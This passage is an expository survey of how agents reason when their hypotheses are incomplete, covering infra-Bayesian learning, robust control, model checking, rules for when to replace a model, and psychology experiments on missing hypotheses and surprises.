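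This replaces realizability with the much weaker assumption that the hypothesis space contains a true partial description of the world, rather than a complete one. Including the hypothesis that anything may happen always satisfies this assumption, but that hypothesis guarantees only the 8 that the agent could have had without learning. The guarantee is useful only if the agent has also thought of a stronger hypothesis that is true.

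Learning limits on what can happen is harder in some ways than learning exact rules. In Kosoy's 2025 setting, the agent predicts a set of possible outcomes. It makes a mistake if the actual outcome is outside the set, or if the set includes an outcome that the true hypothesis rules out. Depending on the hypothesis space, the lowest number of mistakes the agent can guarantee over N rounds stays below a constant, grows roughly as √N, or grows in proportion to N. In the standard version, where each hypothesis predicts a single outcome, the √N case does not occur.

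*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) illustrates the decision rule with a betting game. A powerful predictor, Omega, has two yes-or-no questions and asks one of them. The player can refuse to bet, or answer and win $1.10 if right and lose $1 if wrong. A Bayesian who gives each answer a probability of 1/2 thinks this is a good bet. But Omega knows how he will answer both questions, and asks one he will get wrong if there is one. He would get both right only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents per round on average.

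A Bayesian player could avoid the loss by assuming that his answer affects the truth, but Gelb considers this an odd causal structure to believe in. An infra-Bayesian player allows for every way Omega might pick the question. Whatever answers she gives, one of these ways makes her lose on average, so she refuses to bet.

### Infra-Bayesian learners in 2025 and 2026

Appel and Kosoy proved in 2025 that infra-Bayesian agents can learn in a wide range of problems. In two important classes, regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average regret per round shrinks roughly as 1/√T. However, their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

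Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found an efficient algorithm for the case where actions and outcomes are points in balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis limits the average outcome by linear equations. The learner starts with a small region of average outcomes that it has reason to think possible. It picks the action with the best guaranteed reward, counting outcomes outside the region as increasingly unlikely. When the observed average strays too far from the region, the learner enlarges the region and chooses again. The number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. Their original bound on regret grew roughly as T^(2/3), and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T. Over a million rounds, this reduces the growth factor from 10,000 to 1,000.

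Small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means no efficient algorithm exists unless a widely believed conjecture is false. The problem is NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions) instead of a ball, or if the actions form a general polytope. In these cases, finding the best action is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which finding that action is easy but learning is still hard. Their results weaken the hope that partial hypotheses will let agents avoid the computing problem that makes realizability implausible, because a partial hypothesis can be much shorter than a full description of the world and still be too hard to use.

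*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian agent for simple repeated choices. In the main test, one option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other gives the same reward with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the first option occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent planned for the worst case without assigning a probability to the world being risky. The Bayesian agents in the comparison did assign one.

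| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Credence that the world is risky | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior and no better than one with an accurate prior. It did much worse in mostly safe worlds, where its regret equals the regret from choosing the worse option 99 times. Both agents had considered risky and safe worlds, so the experiment does not test missing hypotheses. Choosing the trapped option loses about 9.6 per round on average in a risky world and gains 0.4 in a safe one. A Bayesian that knew which option gave a reward more often would therefore avoid the trapped option if its credence in a risky world were above 4%. Aryal and colleagues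 acknowledge that their agent's regret grows in proportion to time, so the implementation does not yet achieve the slow growth predicted by the theory.

Critics object that worst-case planning is too pessimistic. In another of Aryal and colleagues' tests, one option pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent always chooses the second, even if the first has paid more often for a long time. Aryal and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that an adversary could be luring the agent towards the first option. But if no adversary is doing this, the agent ignores good evidence.

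Defenders of infra-Bayesianism answer that an agent with more hypotheses would be less cautious. For example, it could include the hypothesis that the first option always has at least a 0.6 probability of paying, and learn to rely on it. The agent would then assume the worst only about what none of its hypotheses restricts. This is a good reply when the agent has suitable hypotheses. Without them, it will be too cautious, and if all its hypotheses exclude something that can happen, the actual worst case can be worse than the one it plans for.

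### Keeping options open

With both robust control and infra-Bayesianism, an agent chooses among actions whose outcomes it can already describe. An agent that expects to understand more later also has a reason to prefer actions that leave it able to use what it learns.

For instance, the food inspector could pay $50 to freeze a sample of each dish after testing it. Suppose that, as far as she can tell, she would learn nothing from the samples that she hadn't learned from the strips. The samples are then worthless under every distribution over strip results, so under robust control she would save the money. But if she thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody will develop a test that would make the samples worth $1,000 to her, freezing them has an expected value of $100, even if she doesn't know how the test would work.

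She does need the 10% and the $1,000. Karni and Vierø's theory allows an agent to have such expectations about consequences it cannot yet describe, but does not determine what they should be. Past experience may help set them. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, note that agents seem to learn to recognise situations in which their awareness is more likely to be limited and to grow. An inspector has better reason to keep samples if her methods have changed every few years than if they have been stable for decades.

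Some choices are hard because the agent expects to understand them only after making them. The philosopher Laurie Paul argued in 2014 that principles of rational choice give no guidance on many life-changing decisions, because one of the options would be a transformative experience. Steele and Stefánsson reply that these decisions are best understood as cases of expected awareness growth. For example, a person deciding whether to become a parent may expect to discover outcomes they had never considered. Postponing the decision keeps both options open for a while but may not give them the understanding they need, since some of it comes only from being a parent.

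Keeping options open can also be a disadvantage when others are competing. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* considers advanced AI systems that might be under pressure to commit to a policy before their rivals do, while still unaware of important possibilities. It proposes that such a system revise its prior when it becomes aware of a new possibility, then use the revised prior to reconsider its commitment. This keeps the system from being stuck with a plan it made in ignorance, but rivals may take a commitment less seriously if a new idea can undo it.

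An agent also uses its current concepts to judge which options it is keeping open, and it can be wrong. The inspector may freeze her samples for later testing and then learn that the new test works only on fresh ones. Money, time and raw data are safer to save than anything chosen for a particular use, because they are useful under many theories.

### When unforeseen consequences dominate

Anthony DiGiovanni argues that unawareness can leave actions incomparable for someone who wants to do the most good for everyone, however far in the future. Suppose programme A's foreseeable effects are 10 units better than programme B's. Both will also have long-run effects that nobody has thought of. If the evidence is compatible with any expected difference in these effects between −100 and 100, the total expected difference could be anywhere from −90 to 110, so the agent cannot conclude that either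 programme is better.

The two are not equally good either. If they were, a slight improvement to A would make it the better option, but adding 5 units to A would only shift the range to between −85 and 115.

Having no reason to expect unforeseen effects to favour A over B, or B over A, isn't evidence that the expected difference is exactly zero. It therefore doesn't support the natural objection that these effects are equally likely to favour either option and so cancel out. Treating unknown possibilities as equally likely also gives different answers depending on how one divides them up, as it did with the kinds of liberal in Pettigrew's example.

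The argument depends heavily on how wide the range is. If the unforeseen effects could change the expected difference by at most 5 units, A would be better. DiGiovanni's conclusion is therefore most plausible for attempts to influence the distant future, where past experience does little to narrow the range. It is less plausible for an inspector who wants to prevent food poisoning this month.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also begin with actions that an agent cannot rank, and use caution to choose between them. This requires the agent to identify a worst case for each action, which it cannot do when it cannot describe some of the consequences, unless it can at least limit how bad they could be. Keeping options open doesn't avoid the difficulty either, because preserving a choice for later can also have unforeseen long-run effects.

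### Nearness in the wrong language

Robust control protects an agent against processes that are near its model. When KL divergence measures the distance, any process that can produce an outcome to which the model gives zero probability is infinitely far away, so the imaginary opponent can never choose it. The bet that pays 10 with probability 0.9 is worth 8.4 at a concern of 0.1. If the model also includes a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 100, the bet's value falls to about −9.7, although its expected value changes by only 0.01. An agent that hasn't thought of this outcome still values the bet at 8.4 and has no protection against the loss.

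A different measure of distance can remove the infinite penalty. The general criterion of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues allows any measure that is zero only when two distributions are identical. Changing the measure helps when the agent has ruled out an outcome it can describe, but the opponent still can't choose distributions that include outcomes the agent has no way to describe.

A missing concept sometimes matters only because it changes the probabilities of things the agent can already observe, such as the temperature of water near a cannon borer. The model's distance from the true process then depends on the situation. The caloric theory made only small errors about mixing hot and cold water, but that did not limit its error about boring cannon. Appel and Kosoy make a similar objection to guarantees based on distance from a model. These guarantees typically require the model to be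 accurate everywhere, but realistic approximations often fail outside particular regions.

The model's distance from the truth may not reflect the problem at all if the missing concept would change what the agent can record or care about. Suppose the inspector tests every dish only for Salmonella, and her model predicts the results perfectly. Her model is then at zero distance from the truth, even if some of the negative dishes contain a toxin she has never heard of.

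Infra-Bayesian hypotheses do not require a measure of nearness, because a partial claim can be exactly true even if the agent lacks the concepts to explain why. A caloric theorist could safely have relied on the claim that a well-stirred mixture of ice and water stays at the freezing point until the ice has melted. The claim that a body can give off only a limited amount of heat would have seemed just as safe, until cannon-boring experiments showed that friction could produce heat for as long as the boring continued. An infra-Bayesian agent could give up the second claim after seeing this result, provided that its hypothesis space already contained a weaker claim that was true.

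## Deciding when to replace a model

Robust control and partial hypotheses let an agent keep using a model it distrusts. At some point the agent may do better to replace the model, but it can't learn when from conditioning, because Bayes' rule only compares its hypotheses with one another. If one hypothesis gives the data a probability of 0.1 and another gives them 0.001, the odds shift by a factor of 100. They would shift by the same factor if the probabilities were 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻²², because rescaling the credences to add up to 1 removes any factor the probabilities share, including one that reflects a shared failure to predict the data.

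Any rule that picks the best-fitting model ignores errors that all the models share. *How to Pick a Model if You Must* (Whitmeyer, 2026) derives such a rule from a few axioms. One axiom requires that extra data not affect the choice if all the models predict them in the same way, even when that prediction is wrong. The paper also considers only rules that always select a model, so rejecting every model is never an option.

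### Comparing real data with simulated data

Statisticians can test a model without a rival by checking whether it generates data like the data they have. Gelman and Shalizi recommend posterior predictive checks, following work by George Box and Donald Rubin in the 1980s. The statistician draws parameter values from the posterior, simulates a data set of the same size as the real one, and repeats this many times. A test statistic T then summarises some feature of each data set. The proportion of simulations in which T exceeds its real value estimates

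Pr(T(y_rep) > T(y) | y),

where y is the real data and y_rep a simulated copy. A value very close to 0 means that the model almost never produces data as extreme as the real ones.

A check can detect only the kinds of failure that its statistic measures. For example, an agent might treat the coin's tosses as independent when each one repeats the previous result with probability 0.9. In 100 tosses with 50 heads, about 89 of the 99 tosses after the first will match the one before. Data simulated from the agent's model contain about 50 matches and rarely more than 65, so the model clearly fails a check that counts matches. If the agent had counted heads instead, it would have found no problem, since the simulations also average about 50 heads.

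Gelman and Shalizi describe a check that changed the conclusion of a study of American state legislatures. The study asked whether redrawing electoral districts favoured one party, and its first model assumed that redistricting shifted partisan bias by the same amount everywhere. A graph showed that past bias predicted later bias much more strongly in states that had not redrawn their districts. A revised model showed that redistricting mainly reduced the bias, whichever party it had favoured. The graph revealed that the first model was wrong before the researchers had a specific alternative in mind.

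Some Bayesians think such checks are illegitimate. Gelman and Shalizi quote Mark Schervish, who wrote in a 1995 textbook that "pure significance tests have no role to play in the Bayesian framework". In his view, an agent that takes other models seriously should add them to its hypothesis space and condition as usual. Gelman and Shalizi reply that nobody can list all the models that might be correct, and they call their own procedure "non-Bayesian checking of Bayesian models". According to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), Gelman regards this philosophy as close to Mayo's. She holds that a model gains support by passing tests that would probably have exposed any errors in it.

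Both sides are partly right about the label. The proportion above is an ordinary posterior probability within the model, but rejecting the model because the proportion is small is not conditioning. Schervish's advice is consistent, but an agent can't follow it without first thinking of the other models.

With enough data, every false model will fail a check, so a failed check is not a sufficient reason to replace a model. Gelman (2008), in *Comment*, accepts in advance that the model is wrong and uses checks to explore how it differs from the data. An agent that must act also needs to decide when the difference is large enough to matter.

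### Reconsidering after an unlikely event

Ortoleva (2010), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, gives a formal rule for an agent that reconsiders its beliefs when something very unexpected happens. The agent has a list of priors, a credence in each of them, and a threshold ε. It follows these steps:

1. It adopts the prior in which it has the most credence and ignores the others.
2. When it receives information, it looks up the probability that the adopted prior gave to it.
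3. If that probability is above ε, it conditions the adopted prior in the usual way.
4. Otherwise, it returns to the full list, updates its credences in all the priors by Bayes' rule, adopts the one that now has the most credence, and conditions that prior on the information.

Ortoleva's example is an investor facing a financial crisis. Suppose she gives a credence of 0.7 to a calm model, in which the chance of a crash is 1% a year, and 0.3 to a turbulent model, in which it is 20%. She begins by planning for a 1% risk. When a crash occurs, she reconsiders both models because the calm model gave it a probability below her threshold of 5%. She compares 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 with 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The turbulent model now has a credence of about 0.9, so she adopts it and plans for a 20% risk. A standard Bayesian would have averaged the two models throughout, and her estimate of the risk would have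 risen from about 7% to 18%.

Ortoleva derives the rule by dropping the axiom that makes standard Bayesians consistent over time and banning circular reactions instead. If learning A would make the agent certain of B, learning B would make it certain of C, and learning C would make it certain of A, then it must have the same beliefs after learning any of the three. The ban permits some changes of belief that the axiom forbids, but it also restricts reactions to events with zero probability, which the axiom does not cover, so neither condition is stronger than the other. With a threshold of zero, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian that can also respond to events it had thought impossible.

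The rule works best for single striking events. Any particular sequence of ten tosses of a fair coin has a probability of 1/1,024, so an agent with a threshold of 0.001 would reconsider the fair-coin model after ten tosses, whatever the results. It might well adopt the same model again. But as the record grows, the probability of the data eventually falls below any positive threshold, and the agent then uses whichever prior on its list is most probable. To make the threshold informative, the agent could apply it to a summary of the data, such as the number of repeated results, as in a model check.

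An agent that abandons a prior, as the food inspector did when she thought of contaminated strips, also becomes dynamically incoherent. *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein 2010) shows that if such changes are rare, a bookmaker can still construct a set of bets on which the agent is sure to lose, but the loss will be small. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) avoids the incoherence by enlarging the set of models. The agent in that paper is uncertain about the experiment that produces its evidence, so a rare signal makes it reconsider while it remains Bayesian. The inspector could have done the same by allowing for faulty strips from the beginning.

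### Switching when a rival fits much better

Ba (2021), in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, studies an agent that changes models only when a rival explains the data much better. The agent uses one model at a time, updates its parameters by Bayes' rule and takes the action that the model recommends. At the start of each period it calculates the Bayes factor

λ = Σ π′(ω′) L′(ω′) / Σ π(ω) L(ω).

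The denominator of λ is the probability of all the data so far under the original model, averaged over its parameter values ω with prior weights π. The numerator is the same quantity for the rival model. The agent switches to the rival if λ rises above a threshold α > 1, and switches back if λ falls below 1/α. An unlikely event therefore has no effect if it was equally unlikely under both models.

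In Ba's main example, an artist chooses an effort a of 0, 1 or 2. His average sales are (a + talent) × demand, and his effort costs a(a + 0.5). His true talent is 1 and true demand is 2, so his best effort is 1. He is wrong about his talent and tries to learn demand from his sales.

| Talent he believes he has | Effort | Average sales | Demand that would explain them | Best effort at that demand |
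|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The overconfident artist blames disappointing sales on low demand and stops trying. At zero effort, his model predicts sales of 2 × 1 = 2, exactly what he gets, so a rival model with the correct talent cannot predict his sales any better. The underconfident artist keeps moving between efforts of 1 and 2, and no single value of demand in his model explains his sales at both. A rival model with the correct talent explains them all, so he eventually abandons his own model however high his threshold is.

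Ba proves that this difference determines which false models can persist, meaning that with positive probability the agent eventually stops switching and keeps the model. A model can persist against every possible rival, including the truth, if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium that the agent has some chance of reaching and never leaving. In such an equilibrium the model predicts the results of the agent's actions perfectly, so no rival can keep gaining evidence against it. Without one, evidence for a correct rival accumulates until it passes any threshold. *Which misspecifications persist* reports a similar result for populations, in which every self-confirming equilibrium resists disruption by a few agents who begin to consider additional models.

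The shop owner who charges $5 therefore can't learn from her sales that her demand curve is false, because it predicts them exactly. The owner who settled on $4 expects 8 sales and makes 11, so she can see that her curve is wrong.

A model also persists only if the agent starts with enough credence in the parameter values that hold in the equilibrium. Suppose the overconfident artist initially treats ten values of demand, including 1, as equally likely. He then puts only a tenth of his prior on the value that turns out to fit. Even if he never makes any effort, the Bayes factor approaches 10 in favour of a rival model that puts all its weight on the true talent and demand. He will switch if his threshold α is 5, but may never switch if it is 20. In general, the prior credence must exceed 1/α.

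This requirement can favor a simple false model over a true one. A model with few parameter values can have its prior concentrated on those that fit, while a correct model that allows for many possibilities must have its prior spread more thinly.

An agent can keep a false model despite visible errors if it considers only similar alternatives. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), an earlier version of Ba's paper, describes a worker who has an ability of 1 but believes it is 2. He also assumes that he is at least as able as his teammate, whose ability is 3. He predicts a team output of 8 and gets 9, and predicts performance reviews of 4 and gets 1. A slightly lower estimate of his own ability would fit the reviews better, but his assumption would then require a lower estimate of his teammate's ability too, which would fit the output worse. He can therefore keep his model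 if he compares it only with slightly different ones that respect the assumption. If he dropped the assumption, the evidence would lead him to his true ability.

### Choosing a threshold

A low threshold makes any model easier to abandon, including a true one. The following example is adapted from the earlier version of Ba's paper. An agent knows that a die is fair and loses $6 whenever it rolls a 1. It can pay 5 cents a roll to use a lucky charm that does nothing. It also considers six rival models, one for each face. Each predicts that, without the charm, its own face has a probability of at least 0.78 and a 1 is slightly more likely than on a fair die. With the charm, all six predict a fair die.

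Whatever the first roll shows, one rival will have given it at least 4.7 times the probability that the true model did. If the threshold is 4, the agent switches to that rival and buys the charm. From then on every model makes the same predictions, so the Bayes factors never change and the agent pays for the charm forever. These rivals resemble the hypotheses tailored to past data that mislead an open-minded Bayesian, except that the agent wrote them all down before the first roll, and one fits by luck because there are enough of them.

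Ba proves that a threshold above the number of rivals restores the original result. For a true model, this follows because the chance that a given rival ever beats it by a factor of α is at most 1/α, so the chance that any of K rivals does so is at most K/α. With six rivals and a threshold of 7, the true model has at least a one in seven chance of never being replaced. A threshold of 600 would raise this to at least 99%.

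Such a high threshold often does little harm. If the owner who charges $4 compared her curve with the true one, an average day's sales would favour the true curve by a factor of about 90, assuming a standard deviation of 1. Even a threshold of a million would delay her switch by only about three days. Small errors take longer to detect. An agent that thinks a coin's chance of heads is 0.59 when it is 0.6 would need about 11,000 tosses to pass a threshold of 10, and about 67,000 to pass a threshold of a million, but it loses little by waiting.

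High thresholds do more harm when the agent's own actions hide the error. The overconfident artist with ten possible values of demand escapes with a threshold of 5 but can remain stuck with a threshold of 20. When he is stuck he makes no effort and so collects no more evidence about his talent, which is why waiting does not help him. Ba's agent never experiments to find out which model is better, because it always acts as if it will keep its current one. An agent that did experiment could have a better chance of escaping even with a high threshold.

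### Why a core theory can survive failed predictions

Comparing two complete models also leaves open which part of a failed model to replace. To predict the path of Uranus from Newton's law of gravity, for example, an astronomer has to assume which bodies are pulling on it. If the prediction fails, either the law or the assumption could be wrong. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, explains how a Bayesian divides the blame between a core theory h and an auxiliary hypothesis a, which connects the theory to observations. Suppose the observed result d is impossible if both are true and certain otherwise. Then, by a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens,

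P(h | d) = P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)] / [1 − P(a | h) P(h)].

Let h be Newton's law and let a be the assumption that no unseen planet is disturbing Uranus. The table gives the result for some invented credences, treating h and a as initially independent.

| Newton's law before | No unseen planet before | Newton's law after | No unseen planet after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
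| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

In the first row, the failed prediction barely lowers the astronomer's credence in the law and almost refutes the auxiliary. An astronomer with these credences can rationally keep the law, without any bias in its favour. If the astronomer had been almost certain that there was no other planet, as in the second row, the failed prediction would have counted mostly against the law.

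Astronomers noticed irregularities in the orbit of Uranus after its discovery in 1781. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently calculated that an unseen planet could explain them, and a year later astronomers found Neptune by telescope. Suppose the search had a 0.9 chance of success if Newton's law was right and only a 0.01 chance if it was wrong. Finding the planet would raise the credence in the law from 0.88 to above 0.998, higher than it was before astronomers noticed the irregularities.

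Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. If an unseen planet near Mercury had seemed as likely as one near Uranus, the anomaly alone would have lowered the credence in Newton's law only to about 0.996. But defending the law then depended on finding Vulcan. If each search had a 0.2 chance of missing a real planet, four failed searches would have reduced the credence to about 0.3. In practice, astronomers could also blame the searches or look for other causes, and many reported seeing Vulcan. Le Verrier died convinced that it existed. General relativity eventually explained the anomaly without it.

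Gershman calls an auxiliary hypothesis "ad hoc" if it has a low prior and a high likelihood, and this definition fits the Neptune and Vulcan hypotheses equally well. Before astronomers searched for the planets, no formula could have distinguished the good hypothesis from the bad one. An agent should therefore prefer auxiliary hypotheses that it can test independently, and count failed tests against the core theory as well as the auxiliary hypothesis.

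The calculation also treats the anomaly as certain if Newton's law is false, which makes the questionable assumption that the unknown alternatives in the catch-all explain it perfectly. If the anomaly had a probability of only 0.1 under those alternatives, the credence in the first row would rise from 0.95 to 0.99 after the failed prediction. Gershman identifies another strong assumption, that the remaining auxiliaries make the anomaly almost certain. An unseen planet does this only if it has the right mass and orbit.

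### Alarms and rivals without new concepts

By about 1900 physicists knew of several results that Newtonian physics could not explain, including Mercury's orbit and the photoelectric effect. Gelman and Shalizi point out that it was clear something would have to change even before relativity and quantum mechanics existed. A model check can likewise show that a model needs to change before anyone has a replacement. Ba's agent would have kept Newtonian physics until somebody proposed a rival, and Ortoleva's would have returned to its list of priors and could have chosen only a theory already on it. Strevens's formula would have moved credence to "Newton's law is false", but nobody can calculate an orbit from that statement.

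Gelman and Shalizi mention a cruder procedure that can work surprisingly well in some circumstances: keep a model until its accumulated error is too large, then pick another at random. This requires a stock of models to pick from, but none of them has to look promising before the current one is dropped.

The details of a failure sometimes suggest the missing idea. The graph of redistricting showed two lines with different slopes, and statisticians already knew how to model that. Astronomers, who had the concept of a planet but not of curved spacetime, used the size of the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit to work out where another planet might be.

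## How people treat missing hypotheses and anomalies

The astronomers who searched for Vulcan knew that their account of Mercury's orbit was incomplete. But people often don't notice that a list of explanations is incomplete, even when they could name some of the missing ones.

### Fault trees with missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. In *Fault Trees* (2012, first published in 1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start. The full version had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch.

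Students who saw the full tree assigned a probability of 0.078 to "all other problems". Other students saw trees with three branches removed. If they had noticed the gap, they would have moved the probability of the missing causes into "all other problems".

| Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share if the missing causes had moved there | Share if the missing causes were impossible |
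|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 0.140 | 0.468 | 0.128 |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 0.227 | 0.611 | 0.167 |

The last column shows the result of dividing the probability of the missing causes among the remaining branches in proportion to their size. The first group's answer is very close to this, so these students judged the car almost as if someone had told them that its starter and ignition were working.

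Experienced garage mechanics did better, but the share they assigned to "all other problems" was still only about half what it should have been. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that adding detail to the tree had little effect, but splitting a branch in two made people consider the problems it covered more important.

The students may have reasonably assumed that whoever drew the tree had included everything that mattered. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this by varying how credible the cover story was. They also asked people to think of causes and to sort them into branches. They concluded that the most general problem is availability, meaning that causes missing from the tree come to mind less easily. Uncertainty about which branch a cause belongs to can make the error worse.

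### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained the fault-tree results in 1994 with support theory. On this theory, people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. Each description A has a degree of support s(A), the strength of the evidence it brings to mind, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

If A₁ and A₂ together cover the same ground as A, then

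s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂),

because naming the parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, or makes them more vivid.

Tversky and Koehler tested the theory by asking 120 Stanford undergraduates to estimate the likelihood of different causes of death in the United States. Students who judged natural causes as a single category gave them 58% on average. Those who judged the parts separately gave heart disease 22%, cancer 18% and other natural causes 33%, for a total of 73%. Similarly, the estimate for unnatural causes was 32% as a single category, but totaled 53% when students judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately.

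The catch-all hypothesis is the vaguest description on any list, so it should lose the most support. In the fault-tree data, the starting system, ignition, vandalism and "all other problems" received a total probability of 0.468 when each had its own branch. Students gave the same causes only 0.140 when a single heading covered them all, which suggests that their combined support fell by more than 80%.

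This suggests that an agent should name as many members of its catch-all as it can before deciding how much probability to reserve. But naming them does not always improve the estimate. Natural causes accounted for about 92% of American deaths, so judging causes separately made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes less accurate. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that atypical examples can also lower an estimate. People gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" than to death from disease.

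Craig Fox and Robert Clemen proposed another explanation in 2005, that people start by dividing probability equally among the categories in front of them and then adjust too little. On their account, a catch-all starts with a seventh of the probability if it is one of seven branches and a quarter if it is one of four, whatever it contains. Pettigrew's example of the two kinds of liberal shows the same dependence on labels.

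### An urn with a new prize

Economists have tested whether people keep their old probability ratios, as reverse Bayesianism requires, when a possibility they had not considered turns up (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*).

A 2021 working paper describes an experiment with 344 students in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe. The students watched 20 draws from an urn that held 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190, then estimated the share of each prize. The experimenters then revealed a second, previously hidden urn and drew a ball from it worth either 15 or 375 tokens. They emptied this urn into the first one and asked for new estimates.

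The estimates for the old prizes fell by about 0.1 each, and on average their ratio hardly changed. It shifted detectably in only one of the four versions of the experiment, and by very little. But only 68 of 343 people kept their ratio exactly the same. In the three versions without a detectable shift, about as many people raised it as lowered it.

Reverse Bayesianism had to be correct here, because adding new balls to an urn cannot change the proportions of the old ones. The result therefore shows that people can follow the rule when it is plainly correct, but not what they would do in a case like Mahtani's, where a guest realises that the flat may have a second tenant. The 2025 paper partly addresses such cases. When the regime could change, so that the new world might not contain the old one, participants eventually replaced their whole view of the old world.

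The students' estimates did not have to add up to 100%, so they could also leave some probability for something new. The experimenters warned about half of them that new balls might be added and did not tell them how many kinds of prize there were. Even so, only 6 of these 193 students left any probability unassigned before the surprise, whereas De Morgan's rule for unseen kinds would have reserved 1/21, or about 5%, after 20 draws. After the surprise, 27 left some unassigned.

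The researchers had not asked these students about unseen prizes. Becker and colleagues' 2023 conference presentation also describes a second experiment, in which 174 Warwick students explored virtual urns of 100 marbles in two to four colours. After each of 30 draws, the students estimated the share of every colour seen so far and the chance of any other colour. They again kept the ratios between previously seen colours roughly constant. The probability they gave to an unseen colour fell as they drew more marbles, but about a third of them still expected one after 30 draws. The two experiments differ in several ways, so the comparison is loose, but asking people directly about the unknown may be enough to make them allow for it.

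When a new colour appeared, students gave it and the remaining unknown colours more total probability than they had given to all unseen colours just before. Becker and colleagues treat this as the effect that support theory predicts. But the draw itself justifies some increase, so only a larger one is evidence of bias. After ten draws, De Morgan's rule gives an unseen colour a probability of 1/11, or 0.09. If the next marble has a new colour, the rule gives that colour 1/12 and any further new colours another 1/12, for a total of 0.17.

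### Caution after a surprise

An agent might reasonably become more careful just after an outcome it did not foresee. Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov (2015) studied this in *Past Experience of Uncertainty Affects Risk Aversion*, with 508 participants in Maastricht. In the three main groups, people made 16 choices between a sure amount and the same lottery. One group knew all the prizes and their probabilities, and another knew only the prizes. The third group started with a list of positive prizes that they knew was incomplete, and later discovered that they could also lose €1, win a Twix bar or lose €20.

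Everyone then made 16 further choices in which they knew all the prizes and probabilities. The group that had faced surprises chose the lottery 8.9 times on average, compared with 9.6 for the group that had known everything. The difference is small because people who had faced surprises chose lotteries with a narrow spread of prizes more often and those with a wide spread less often. In Mengel and colleagues' statistical model, the spread deterred them about 90% more than it deterred the group that had known everything. The pattern was similar in another group whose last surprise was a possible gain of €20 instead of a loss, so bad news cannot explain it.

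Later experiments did not find such a general effect. In *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, Ma and Schipper (2017) measured how 437 participants in California valued a lottery before and after playing a different one. In some groups, the second lottery had hidden prizes, and the screen showed "Surprise!" when one came up. The surprises had no significant effect on how participants valued the first lottery. But participants valued only that one lottery, which they already knew well, so they had little reason to suspect that it held surprises too.

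Araujo and Piermont (2023), in *Unawareness and risk taking*, report a result that may reconcile the two. They gave people a task whose solutions are hard to find but easy to recognise, so people realised when they had missed something. This experience alone did not affect later risk-taking. But people who had missed more were more cautious when the later gamble was described in the terms of the earlier task than when it was described neutrally. If this holds generally, people treat a surprise as a warning about one subject, not about all their concepts. That is sensible if the gaps in their knowledge are confined to that subject. For example, a food inspector who has learned about contaminated strips has reason to distrust other test kits, but not unrelated instruments such as her bathroom scales.

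Telling people that something unknown may happen does not always make them cautious. In the first urn experiment, before the surprise, students who knew that new balls might arrive demanded about 137 tokens to give up a draw, while those who did not know demanded 110. Becker and colleagues suggest that hope outweighed fear, but they add that asking for a selling price tends to produce higher values for more uncertain prospects.

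### Evidence that does not fit

In 1949 the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed playing cards to 28 students. Some cards had the wrong colour, such as a black three of hearts or a red six of spades. They showed each card for increasing lengths of time until the student identified it correctly. Students needed an average of 28 milliseconds to identify normal cards and 114 to identify altered ones. They still failed to identify about a tenth of the altered cards after a full second.

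Nearly all the students at first mistook at least one altered card for a normal one, for instance a black three of hearts for a three of spades. About half reported a compromise, such as a purple six. Some became confused, and one said, "I'm not even sure now what a spade looks like." Students who had already identified one altered card needed less time to identify the next.

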